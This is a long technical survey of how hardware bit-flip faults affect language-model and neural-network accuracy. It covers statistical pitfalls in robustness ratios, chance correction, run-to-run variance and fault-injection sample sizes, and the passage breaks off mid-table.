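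On average, a fault lowered the score by 2.28%. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with faults in its weights. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% in the same test. Every run contained a fault, so these losses apply to answers produced with a fault present.

Faults in weights did more harm than faults in computed values. Reagen and colleagues had found the same in image networks, and the main reason is again that the network reuses its weights. A corrupted weight affects every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and the next layer spreads the damage further. A corrupted computed value affects only one token at first, and the next normalisation layer, which rescales the values, often keeps the error from spreading.

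Sun and colleagues suggest that hardware designers would gain more from protecting memory than from reducing computation errors. The ratios alone don't support this, because they don't measure how often each kind of fault occurs. In a processor with error correction, two flips in the same weight may be much rarer than an error in the arithmetic circuits.

Scores fell by 3.2% on average when the model had to write its answer and by 1.65% when it chose between options. Written answers are more fragile because each token depends on the ones before it. Yang's talk *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* shows a problem about two cousins' ages in which a fault turned 31 + 6 into 31 − 6. The later steps built on the mistake, so the model answered 2 instead of 14.

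Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B also kept more of their accuracy on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning than when prompted for only the final number, because they sometimes recovered from a wrong step. Scoring may also account for part of the gap between written and multiple-choice answers, since a badly damaged model can still get some multiple-choice questions right by chance.

### Error margins for a ratio

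A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its uncertainty is lopsided. The uncertainty of its logarithm is more symmetric, so Sun and colleagues calculated their 95% error margins on the logarithm and converted the endpoints back to ratios, a method they took from medical statistics.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without faults and 665 of 1,000 with them. The figures are invented. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* gives the usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm, which here is

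√(1/665 − 1/1000 + 1/700 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.0305.

The interval then takes three steps:

1. The ratio is 665 / 700 = 0.95, and its natural logarithm is −0.0513.
2. The margin is 1.96 × 0.0305 = 0.0598, so the logarithm lies between −0.1111 and 0.0085.
3. Converting back gives a ratio between 0.895 and 1.009.

The interval includes 1, so this test cannot rule out that the faults did no harm on average.

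But the formula assumes two independent groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not. A fault-injection study usually tests the model on the same questions with and without faults. Hirji and Fagerland (2011) point out in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* that the standard error for paired results can't be calculated from the two totals alone. It depends on how many individual answers changed.

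If 40 right answers turn wrong and 5 wrong answers turn right, the total also falls from 700 to 665. The standard error for paired data is then √((40 + 5) / (700 × 665)) ≈ 0.0098, and the interval runs from 0.932 to 0.968, so the loss is now clear. In the medical simulations of *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, ignoring the pairing made intervals only 5% to 17% longer. Here it lengthens the interval much more because most answers stay the same.

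The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong, but a translation can be partly right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the true margins for their translation and summary scores are narrower than the ones they plot.

### Does 0.95 mean the same for every score?

A model that keeps 0.95 of its accuracy gives 5% fewer right answers. The same relative drop in BLEU score could mean that one translation in twenty has turned to gibberish or that every translation is slightly worse. Some translations might not be worse at all, because BLEU compares wording, and a correct synonym can lower the score.

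Two metrics can give different results for the same text. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the part of a model that chooses which of its sub-networks handle each token, the translations' scores fell by 2.1% on BLEU and 1.8% on chrF++.

Fault-free scores show how much the scales differ. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, list the scores of several language models, including GPT2 and Llama3.2-3B, which has about 26 times as many weights:

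| Test | GPT2 | Llama3.2-3B | GPT2's score as a share of Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | 11.66 | 12.86 | 91% |
| Last word of a passage (accuracy) | 32.56% | 70.04% | 46% |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 1.14% | 25.85% | 4% |

If faults made Llama3.2-3B lose 9% of its ROUGE-1 score, it would summarise about as well as GPT2 by that measure. If they made it lose 9% of its accuracy at predicting the last word, it would still score about 64%, nearly twice GPT2's score. The two losses have the same ratio but are hardly equivalent, so averaging them, as the 2.28% figure does, gives a number with no clear practical meaning. The ratio is safer for comparing models on the same task and metric.

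Even then, the ratio doesn't show how well each model performed without faults. Sun and colleagues found that versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all of their performance under faults, while the 16-bit version lost more. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions started with slightly lower accuracy, but the ratio doesn't reflect this because it divides each version's performance under faults by its own fault-free performance.

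### A ratio above 1

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids false or misleading answers, accuracy rose considerably under computation faults, so the ratio was above 1. This doesn't mean the faults made the model more truthful in general.

Wrong answers are often easier to change than right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after compression, which disturbs the weights slightly. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the probability of the top option exceeded that of the second by an average of 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A hardware fault disturbs a model differently, often with one very large error, but a narrow lead should be easier to overturn in either case.

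Gains and losses can also cancel in an average, which makes a model that is sensitive to faults look resilient. Sun and colleagues rank TruthfulQA as the most resilient task because its average change was only 0.04%. But accuracy rose under computation faults, so it presumably fell under weight faults by enough to cancel the gain.

### Perplexity has no ceiling

None of the tasks in the table above uses perplexity, which would be hard to put on the same chart. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one the model gave to each actual token. A perfect model would score 1, and worse models score higher, with no upper limit. The ratio of the score under faults to the fault-free score therefore rises with damage.

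Inverting the ratio brings it back between 0 and 1 for a damaged model, but the result then depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after dividing. Suppose that the fault-free perplexity is 10, and that 99 of 100 trials with faults also give 10 while one gives 6,000. The average perplexity is 69.9, so the model seems to keep 10 / 69.9 = 0.14 of its performance. If the experimenter instead calculates a ratio for each trial and then averages the ratios, the result is 0.99. Both figures are correct, but the one bad trial largely determines the first and barely affects the second.

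Differences in perplexity are also hard to compare without the starting values. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, report that their protection method reduced one model's accuracy drop by 9.27 and improved another's perplexity by 36.35 points. A 36-point improvement would be a large gain if perplexity fell from 40 to about 4, but would hardly matter if it fell from 1,036 to 1,000.

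### Damaged text behind a steady score

Sun and colleagues warn that accuracy can make a model look resilient when the quality of its text has fallen significantly. The multiple-choice tests are almost bound to miss such a decline because the model writes no text. It gives each option a score, and the software picks the highest. In the mathematics test, the model does write text, but accuracy depends only on the final number.

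The team found two types of wrong answers to the mathematics problems. Some were distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens, and others were fluent but subtly wrong. Yang gives an example of each for a problem about a bag of sweets that weighs 2,600 grams. In one run the model used 5 chocolate bars instead of 25 and reached 1,800 grams through otherwise sensible steps. In another it printed a long row of exclamation marks. Both errors reduce accuracy equally, although a simple filter could catch the exclamation marks and a reader might well believe the answer of 1,800 grams.

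Weight faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, and computation faults distorted about 1%. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, because computation faults distorted fewer than 0.1% of Falcon3-7B's outputs. Flips in the top two bits of a number caused most of the distorted text, and flips in the fraction bits caused none. Subtly wrong answers were the majority in every case except Qwen2.5-7B with weight faults.

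This breakdown covers only answers that were already wrong, so it cannot show how often a right answer came with damaged text. The translation experiment with the flipped selection bits is more useful for that. The faults changed which sub-networks the model used in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. About 37% of all translations changed, while BLEU fell by only 2.1%. Many of the changes may have been harmless, such as one synonym replacing another, but checking this would require reading the translations.

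An overall score also doesn't show which aspects of a generated video a fault damages most. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* reports that a single fault can lower a video model's overall performance by up to 3.7%, and that faults do more damage to whether the video shows what it should than to its visual quality.

### Two meanings of silent data corruption

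Researchers who count silent data corruptions must choose a reference to compare each answer with. Sun and colleagues use the correct answer for multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Chai and colleagues use the model's fault-free output and count a corruption if even one token differs.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right without faults. With faults, 30 right answers turn wrong and 25 wrong answers turn right, so 695 are right:

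| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0.5 points |
| Robustness ratio | 0.993 |
| Right answers that turned wrong | 3.0% of all answers |
| All wrong answers under faults | 30.5% |
| Answers that differ from the fault-free run | at least 5.5% |

Accuracy fell by half a point, a net loss of five correct answers, but at least 55 answers changed. The true number is probably higher, because some wrong answers may have changed to different wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues found that including such changes raised their count by 43% on MMLU. The same increase here would raise the 55 to about 79.

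A literal reading of the comparison with the correct answer gives a corruption rate of 30.5%, because it counts the 275 questions that the model got wrong both times. Those mistakes have nothing to do with hardware, so a study that uses this definition should either start with questions that the model answers correctly or subtract its ordinary mistakes.

Comparing with the fault-free output avoids that problem but can count trivial changes. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) flipped high-order bits in the running sums of a medical language model. The text changed in 84.9% of trials, but the answer extracted from it changed in only 5.8%. The lower figure is enough for a program that reads only the chosen option, but a hospital that puts the whole explanation in a patient's file would also need to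 know what changed when the answer stayed the same.

Some answers can change even when there is no fault. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking a model that makes decisions, describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland first count the changes caused by restarting the software or grouping requests differently, then report only the excess over that baseline. Fault-injection studies could do the same by running the fault-free model twice. Sun and colleagues switched off random sampling and found that scores differed by less than 0.03% between their two kinds of hardware. This is reassuring, but individual answers could have changed in ways that cancelled out in the scores.

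### Counting crashes as well as wrong words

Chai and colleagues injected faults at a lower level than Sun and colleagues did. They flipped bits in the registers that a graphics processor's instructions read. Some of those instructions calculate memory addresses, and a corrupted address can crash the program.

They classified each run as unaffected, silently corrupted or crashed, and called the combined share of the last two the model vulnerability factor. Across six models, this factor averaged 21.7% with one fault and 85.6% with eight. If each fault acted independently, the figure for eight would be 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently, much as they did in Meta's recommendation model.

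Crashes made up much of the total. Flips in the low-order bits crashed about 17% of runs and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent errors much more often, at rates of about 24% in GPT2 and Llama3.2. Measuring only the accuracy of finished runs would miss most of the failures from low-order bits.

The team also measured functional probability, the share of all runs that end with a correct result. For tasks with a right answer, they chose a single question that the model reliably answered correctly, so faults could only lower the share. This is clearer than a ratio that can exceed 1, but one question is a very small sample. GPT2 solves about 1% of the GSM8K problems, and its tolerance on one that it can solve is weak evidence about the test as a whole.

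The choice of measure may explain why the two studies disagree about mathematics. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task in Sun and colleagues' study but one of the more tolerant in Chai and colleagues', where some models still answered correctly about 60% of the time after eight faults. The steepest falls in the later study were on perplexity and summaries. Those tasks have no single right answer, so a run presumably counted as correct only if its score stayed the same, which is a much stricter test than reaching the right number.

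The results for model size also conflicted. In all three model families, the larger version had a lower vulnerability factor than the smaller one but was less reliable on the GSM8K question. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and resilience in five versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

### How the answers fail

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the weights of language models at rates from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10,000. They sorted the bad answers into four types: faulty reasoning in fluent text, drifting between languages, stopping too early, and nonsense tokens. They also recorded the share of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

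On competition mathematics, faulty reasoning was the main failure at the lowest flip rates. Language drift and early stopping appeared as the rate rose, and nonsense became the main failure at the highest rates. The change was more sudden on programming problems. Faulty logic was the main failure up to a flip rate of 1 in a billion, and above that every failed answer was nonsense.

A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits. At a flip rate of 1 in a trillion, one of the lowest tested, it would average 0.11 flips, and about nine copies in ten would have no fault. Unless the team excluded problems that the models fail even without faults, many of the reasoning errors at that rate must be ordinary mistakes.

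The shares also describe only the answers that failed. If faulty reasoning falls from 90% of failures to 30%, it has still become more common if the total number of failures more than tripled. Readers need the share of problems solved to know whether that happened. Together, the two measures could help an engineer choose a safeguard. A check for repeated or malformed text would catch most failures at high flip rates, but at low rates somebody would have to check the reasoning.

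## Absolute accuracy across thirteen tasks: the problem of guessing, 2026

Sun and colleagues divided every score by its fault-free value. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, by Huang, Di and Li, instead reports accuracy with and without faults for three language models on thirteen tasks. Readers can use these figures to calculate an accuracy drop or a robustness ratio for any task, but which tasks suffer most depends on the measure. Much of the difference comes from guessing. A model that can no longer answer yes-or-no questions or write programs may still get half of the questions right by luck, but it will get none of the programs right.

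### One flip at one of three stages

The three models are Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights. In nine of the tasks, the model chooses between given answers, and in the other four it solves mathematics problems or writes short programs. The team's tool, LLMFI, flips one bit per trial at a random place in the model, either in a computed value or in a stored weight. The team ran ten trials for each question and setting. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not change their answers.

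LLMFI also controls when the fault happens. A language model begins with the prefill stage, in which it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results. It normally produces its first token in the same pass, but LLMFI makes producing that token a separate stage so that it can inject faults there alone. In the decode stage, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time.

The stage made a large difference, as two of the tasks show. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and HumanEval consists of programming problems that the team checked by running the model's code. These are average accuracies for the three models:

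| Stage of the fault | BoolQ, computed value | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, computed value | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.71% | 83.71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| Decode | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

The table includes the study's largest average losses, about 4.25 points in multiple choice and 5.01 in written answers, both from faults at the first token. In a multiple-choice task, that token is usually the whole answer, so a later fault can't change it. Corrupted weights do less harm to BoolQ at this stage because the model processes only one token of the prompt, which gives them few chances to cause errors. A program is much longer, so a corrupted weight can keep causing errors as the model writes it.

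These losses do not show how much harm a fault at a random time would do. Generating a 200-token program takes one first-token step and 199 decode steps, so a fault during generation will nearly always hit the decode stage. A corrupted computed value at that stage lowered HumanEval accuracy by only 0.44 points.

### The price of a repair

Raw accuracies also show how much a protection lowers accuracy when there is no fault. Huang, Di and Li found that the most fragile part of a layer was the step that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. They switched this step to 8-bit integers in Phi and tested the model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With a computation fault at the first token, the switch raised accuracy from 81.76% to 83.01% and the robustness ratio from 0.960 to 0.984.

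But the change also lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. The protected model gains 1.25 points when a fault occurs and loses 0.81 points when none does, so it is more accurate overall only if such a fault affects at least 39% of answers. For BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. Hardware with fault rates this high would need replacing. The team notes that better methods of converting to integers might reduce the loss.

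Another of their protections avoids this problem. The model generates its first token twice and starts again if the copies differ. This caught 82.2% of the computation faults that lowered accuracy during the first two stages and made users wait 3.37% longer for the first token.

### Two tasks and three rankings

Computation faults at the first token lowered accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47% on BoolQ and from 42.43% to 38.48% on HumanEval. The drop was larger on BoolQ in percentage points, but larger on HumanEval relative to fault-free accuracy.

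Neither comparison allows for guessing. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% for a choice between two answers and practically zero for writing a program. The chance-corrected ratio subtracts it from both accuracies:

chance-corrected ratio = (Af − chance level) / (A0 − chance level).

For BoolQ, the corrected ratio is (79.47 − 50) / (83.71 − 50) = 29.47 / 33.71 = 0.874. The correction doesn't change HumanEval's ratio, so BoolQ again looks worse. Huang, Di and Li give only accuracies, and we calculated the ratios from their averages.

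| Measure | BoolQ | HumanEval | Task that suffers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 4.24 points | 3.95 points | BoolQ |
| Robustness ratio | 0.949 | 0.907 | HumanEval |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 0.874 | 0.907 | BoolQ |

Phi and DeepSeek each show the same reversals. Gemma's results degraded more on HumanEval by all three measures, a difference between the models that the average doesn't show. When the faults are in weights instead of computed values, results on HumanEval also degrade more by every measure.

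Researchers who compare undamaged language models already correct for guessing. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a public ranking of models in which the random baseline counts as zero. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on training data, uses the formula (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) because its tests have different numbers of answer options. On that scale, BoolQ's score falls from 67.4% to 58.9%. This 8.5-point drop is more than twice HumanEval's.

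The correction is less common in studies of damaged models. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) uses the same chance-corrected ratio to measure the effects of compression and random damage. Wang and Bagci also rechecked earlier rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of the 13 they could recompute, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks with the same answer format.

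Even a perfect correction for guessing would not make BoolQ and HumanEval scores comparable, because the tasks also differ in answer format, with one word for BoolQ and a program for HumanEval. Wang and Bagci found that models lose the ability to write an answer before they lose the ability to pick it from a list, and they recommend comparing only tasks that share a format.

### Which chance level is right?

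Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected the questions in *BoolQ* from real Google searches. "Yes" is the correct answer to about 62% of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 62%. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compares models with two baselines, choosing randomly among the options and always giving the most common answer.

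The corrected ratio falls from 0.874 to 0.803 if the chance level is set to 62.17%, the share of "yes" answers in BoolQ's development set. The right chance level depends on how a damaged model answers. A model that guesses "yes" and "no" equally often scores 50%, however unbalanced the questions are. One that always answers "yes" scores 62%, and one that always answers "no" scores 38%.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a share s of faults destroy the model's ability to answer and the rest do nothing. If the ruined runs have an average accuracy of f, then

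Af = (1 − s) × A0 + s × f,

which rearranges to

1 − s = (Af − f) / (A0 − f).

The right-hand side is the chance-corrected ratio with f as the chance level. If f is correct, this ratio is the share of runs that survive. The plain robustness ratio is the special case in which ruined runs score zero. For BoolQ, the share of ruinous faults would be 5.1% if ruined runs scored zero, 12.6% if they scored 50%, and 19.7% if they scored 62%.

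HumanEval loses 9.3% of its accuracy, and BoolQ matches that when f is about 38%. BoolQ is therefore affected more than HumanEval if ruined runs produce "yes" and "no" equally often or favour "yes", and less if they mostly produce nonsense that matches neither answer.

There is evidence for both kinds of behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Wang and Bagci found that badly damaged models' yes-or-no answers drifted towards the more common one, which would put f above 50%. But Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* that some single flips make a model abandon the options altogether. They tested 64 bits that one attack method had picked out in Llama-2-7B. Flipping any one of 60 of these made the model's preferred next token something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions.

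With 63 of the 64 flips, accuracy still stayed between about 24% and 42%. The team apparently graded the model by comparing only its scores for A to D, so it was assigned one of those letters even when its highest-scoring output was a blank line. Grading the generated text would have marked those answers wrong. The chance level therefore depends on the grading method as well as the number of options. *SBFA* (2025) describes single-flip attacks that push accuracy close to zero, where the corrected ratio becomes negative.

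LLMFI's multiple-choice results come from text that the model generates, so nonsense should score zero. Results for individual bits suggest that the model often produces nonsense at the first token. In Phi, flipping the top exponent bit of a computed value during prefill cut BoolQ accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flips at other positions did far less harm. Spread over all 16 bit positions, that loss is 1.3 points, almost exactly the average loss at that stage, so the top exponent bit could account for nearly all the damage.

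At the first token, Phi's average loss was 4.65 points. If the top exponent bit again caused all the harm and ruined runs scored 50%, the average loss could not exceed 34 / 16, or about 2.1 points. Either other bits also matter at this stage, or many ruined runs do worse than guessing. The second explanation would support setting the chance level below 50%, and perhaps using the plain ratio. The evidence is rough, though, because accuracy for one of the other bit positions was 92.89%, well above the fault-free figure, which suggests a small or different sample of questions.

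Guessing can also distort comparisons between models on the same test. Wang and colleagues grouped bit flips by relative accuracy drop, with one group for drops of at least 0.5. Of the 64 bits chosen by the same attack method in each model, 62 reached that group in Mistral-7B but only one did in Llama-2-7B. These counts are misleading as a measure of fragility because Mistral started at 64.1% accuracy and Llama at 47.1%. A fall to 25%, the chance level for four options, is a relative drop of 0.61 for Mistral but only 0.47 for Llama, so Llama would have to do worse than guessing to reach 0.5. Llama's perplexity passed 1,000 for 61 of the 64 flips, compared with 48 for Mistral, so its language ability was hardly better preserved.

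### Models that barely beat guessing

Huang, Di and Li warn that fault-tolerance results mean little unless the model does well without faults, because otherwise noise dominates. One of their examples is *XCOPA* (2020), a test of everyday cause and effect in 11 languages. The model chooses the more plausible of two alternatives, so random guessing would average 50%. Some of the languages, such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, have little text for models to learn from, and the three models score close to chance.

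The models' average accuracy falls from 55.72% to 54.37% with computation faults at the first token. The plain ratio is 0.976, the third best of the thirteen tasks. But the models were only 5.72 points above chance without faults, and the faults removed 1.35 of those points, so the corrected ratio is 0.764, lower than for BoolQ or HumanEval.

Many more answers may also have changed than the net loss suggests. A wrong answer that changes always becomes right in a test with two options, whereas in a test with four, as Dutta and colleagues point out, a random change has only a one in three chance of making it right. If faults changed right and wrong XCOPA answers at the same rate, about 12% of all answers would have to change to produce a net loss of 1.35 points.

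The correction makes this loss visible, but it also magnifies any error in the measurement. If the accuracy under faults were one point higher, XCOPA's plain ratio would rise by 0.018 and its corrected ratio by 0.175. For BoolQ, the corrected ratio would rise by only 0.030. The results for individual models show how unstable the XCOPA figure is:

| Model | Fault-free | With faults | Robustness ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
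|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 59.67% | 58.79% | 0.985 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek | 54.26% | 52.08% | 0.960 | 0.488 |
| Gemma | 53.22% | 52.24% | 0.982 | 0.696 |

Phi and Gemma lose nearly the same number of points, but Gemma's corrected ratio is much lower because its fault-free accuracy is only slightly above chance. DeepSeek's corrected ratio is sensitive to small differences in accuracy. It is 0.49, which suggests that the model loses half its ability, but it would have been 0.64 if fault-free accuracy had been one point lower and accuracy under faults had been the same.

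The small drop on the team's other example, a multilingual exam called MMMLU, is harder to explain by guessing. Its questions have four options, and accuracy falls from 43.63% to 43.14%, for a corrected ratio of 0.974. If the models lost the same share of their above-chance accuracy as they did on ARC, the drop would be about 1.05 points, roughly twice the measured 0.49. A weak baseline leaves less accuracy to lose, but something else, possibly noise, must explain why the drop is smaller still.

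One remedy is to leave out tasks on which the undamaged model does poorly. Wang and Bagci use a task only if the undamaged model scores at least 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score. That means at least 70% accuracy with two options, 55% with four, and 40% for written answers, which can't be guessed. This rule excludes XCOPA and MMMLU, while BoolQ passes easily and HumanEval only just.

The rule also weakens one of Wang and Bagci's conclusions. Using the LLMFI results, they calculate that two-option tasks lose 12% to 24% of their accuracy above chance, while the mathematics test GSM8K loses 3.6%. They say this reverses the original ranking, in which code and BoolQ lost the most points. The larger losses come from XCOPA and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and both average below 70% accuracy without faults. The two that pass, BoolQ and a test of everyday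 physical reasoning called PIQA, lose 12.6% and 11.8%. HumanEval also loses 11.8% when the first-token fault is in a weight, so the apparent gap between two-option tasks and tasks with written answers depends heavily on which written task is used for the comparison.

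## How much results vary between runs, and how many injections are enough

Accuracy under faults also varies from run to run, sometimes by more than the difference a researcher wants to measure. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested whether pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights to save memory, makes the network more fragile. They used adversarial training on a small digit-reading network, including images altered to fool it in the training data. They pruned up to 80% of the weights, retrained the network, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero to imitate stuck-at faults. They ran the whole experiment five times, each time from different random starting weights.

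The table gives the mean accuracy on ordinary images, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of weights stuck at zero | 80% of weights stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 11.80% ± 0.39 |
| 20% | 98.35% ± 0.12 | 80.89% ± 13.83 | 12.20% ± 1.64 |
| 40% | 98.32% ± 0.15 | 93.60% ± 1.36 | 12.81% ± 2.01 |
| 60% | 98.39% ± 0.18 | 89.10% ± 7.02 | 11.42% ± 0.13 |
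| 80% | 98.33% ± 0.19 | 72.36% ± 16.96 | 12.54% ± 2.11 |

Dangarikar and Merkel found no clear or consistent advantage for any pruning level, although the middle column seems to show that moderate pruning protects a network, with accuracy 23 points higher at 40% pruning than with none. They describe their results as "consistent directional patterns" rather than precise measurements.

### What five runs can establish

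Their caution is justified. With a standard deviation of 31.10 points over five runs, the standard error of the unpruned network's mean is 31.10 / √5, or 13.9 points. The 23-point gap is only 1.7 times that. If pruning made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Picking the best and worst of five pruning levels makes a large chance gap even more likely.

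The mean and standard deviation also don't show the result of each run. The unpruned network's figures would fit four runs at about 84% and one at 15%, but they would also fit three runs at 93% and two at 36%. In the second case, most of the unpruned networks did as well as the pruned ones, and the main question would be why the other two did so much worse.

The small standard deviation at 40% pruning is also weak evidence. It shows that none of the five networks collapsed, but even if one in five collapsed on average, five runs would include no collapse about a third of the time.

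Five runs are enough to show that pruning and retraining barely reduce fault-free accuracy, and that every version is close to guessing when 80% of its weights are stuck. Results vary most at fault rates in between, where some networks still work and others have failed. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern with bit flips. At a flip rate of 0.01%, their ordinary 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had an average error of 4.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. At 1%, the error was 72.7% and the standard deviation 6.35 points. At 1.5%, the error was 87.4%, close to guessing, and the standard deviation had fallen to 2.47 points.

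The number of runs needed therefore depends on the fault level. To know a mean accuracy to within e points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs roughly

runs = (1.96 × standard deviation / e)².

A margin of error of 1 point requires about 7 runs if the standard deviation is 1.36, and about 3,700 if it is 31.10. A margin of 5 points reduces the larger number to about 150. These numbers are rough because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

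Dangarikar and Merkel also compared adversarial training with ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault levels, and the two curves separated after about 20% of the weights were stuck. The large spread between runs begins at the same point, so this result, too, is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### The mean, the median and the worst tenth

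An average can mislead even over many runs. Reagen and colleagues tested 100 fault patterns on LeNetCNN, one of the digit readers in the Ares experiments, at a flip rate of 1 in 1,000. The mean error was 12.2%, but the median was 6.8%. Under the few harmful patterns that raised the mean, the network kept getting particular digits wrong instead of making scattered mistakes. In the worst cases, it misread about half of the ten digits and still recognised the others.

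The two figures could come from, for example, 90 patterns with an error of 6.8% and ten with an average error of 61%. Suppose a manufacturer sells chips with this network, each with its own fixed pattern of faulty memory cells. A typical buyer gets an error of 6.8%. The mean of 12.2% is the right figure for predicting the total number of misread digits across all the chips. The manufacturer could not learn from either figure that one buyer in ten would get a chip that misreads most digits.

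Using the median instead of the mean can also change a network's bit-flip tolerance. LeNetCNN is 99.1% accurate without faults, so it needs at least 89.2% accuracy to keep 90% of that. At this flip rate, its median accuracy of 93.2% meets the requirement, but its mean accuracy of 87.8% does not.

Fewer papers measure the worst cases. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the k-th percentile performance, the accuracy that only the worst k% of cases fall below, and recommend a small k, such as 1. They study chips that calculate inside analog memory, where the stored weights are all slightly off, but the measure would work equally well for bit flips.

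Estimating how bad the worst cases are takes many more random fault patterns than estimating the median. Five patterns miss the worst tenth 59% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one pattern from the worst tenth takes 29 patterns, and for the worst hundredth it takes 299. Random sampling is not a practical way to find the very worst case. Qin, Zheng and colleagues report that the average can look stable after 100,000 random runs that still miss the worst combinations of small variations by a wide margin. A directed search found combinations that pushed the error close to 100%.

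### The sample-size formula

Single-fault experiments usually ask a simpler question: what share of all possible faults would cause a failure? Opinion pollsters face much the same problem when they estimate the share of voters who support a candidate. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, complained that researchers routinely tested a random selection of faults without ever stating how much confidence the results deserved. They proposed a way to calculate the number of injections, which has since become standard for neural networks:

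n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))).

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the share of faults that cause a failure. The value of t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Because p is unknown before the experiment, researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights. Each weight has 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, so N is 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144. For 99% confidence and a margin of 1 percentage point:

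1. t² × p × (1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.25 = 1.6641.
2. e² × (N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 = 1,717.4.
3. n = 17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4 / 1.6641) ≈ 16,625.

The size of the network hardly affects how many injections are needed. MobileNetV2 has 141,029,376 possible faults, eight times as many as the smaller network, but needs only 14 more injections. The margin of error matters far more, because halving it requires about four times as many injections unless the sample already includes a large share of the possible faults.

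The formula assumes that each injection has only two possible outcomes, that the outcomes are independent, that the number of injections is fixed in advance, and that every injection has the same chance of causing a failure. The last assumption holds if the researcher draws faults at random from the complete list, because each draw then has the same chance of picking a dangerous bit, even though some bits in a neural network are far more dangerous than others. The estimate for the whole network is therefore sound. The assumption fails when the researcher uses the same sample to compare layers or bit positions.

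The formula also doesn't account for how much damage a failure does, because it allows only two outcomes. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, used it to choose up to 1,550 flips for each layer of a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They measured the share of pixels whose label changed. The mean was 4.21%, but the standard deviation was 16.91% because flips at a few locations did severe damage and most did very little. A designer deciding what to protect would learn more from a list of the most damaging locations than from the mean.

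### Checking samples against every possible fault

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked the sampling method by injecting all 17 million faults into ResNet-20 and all 141 million into MobileNetV2, one at a time. The ResNet-20 campaign took about 37 days. They then compared the true failure rate of each layer with estimates from four kinds of sample, all designed for a 1-point margin at 99% confidence:

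| How the sample was drawn | ResNet-20 injections | Average margin per layer | MobileNetV2 injections | Average margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 points | 16,639 | 3.28 points |
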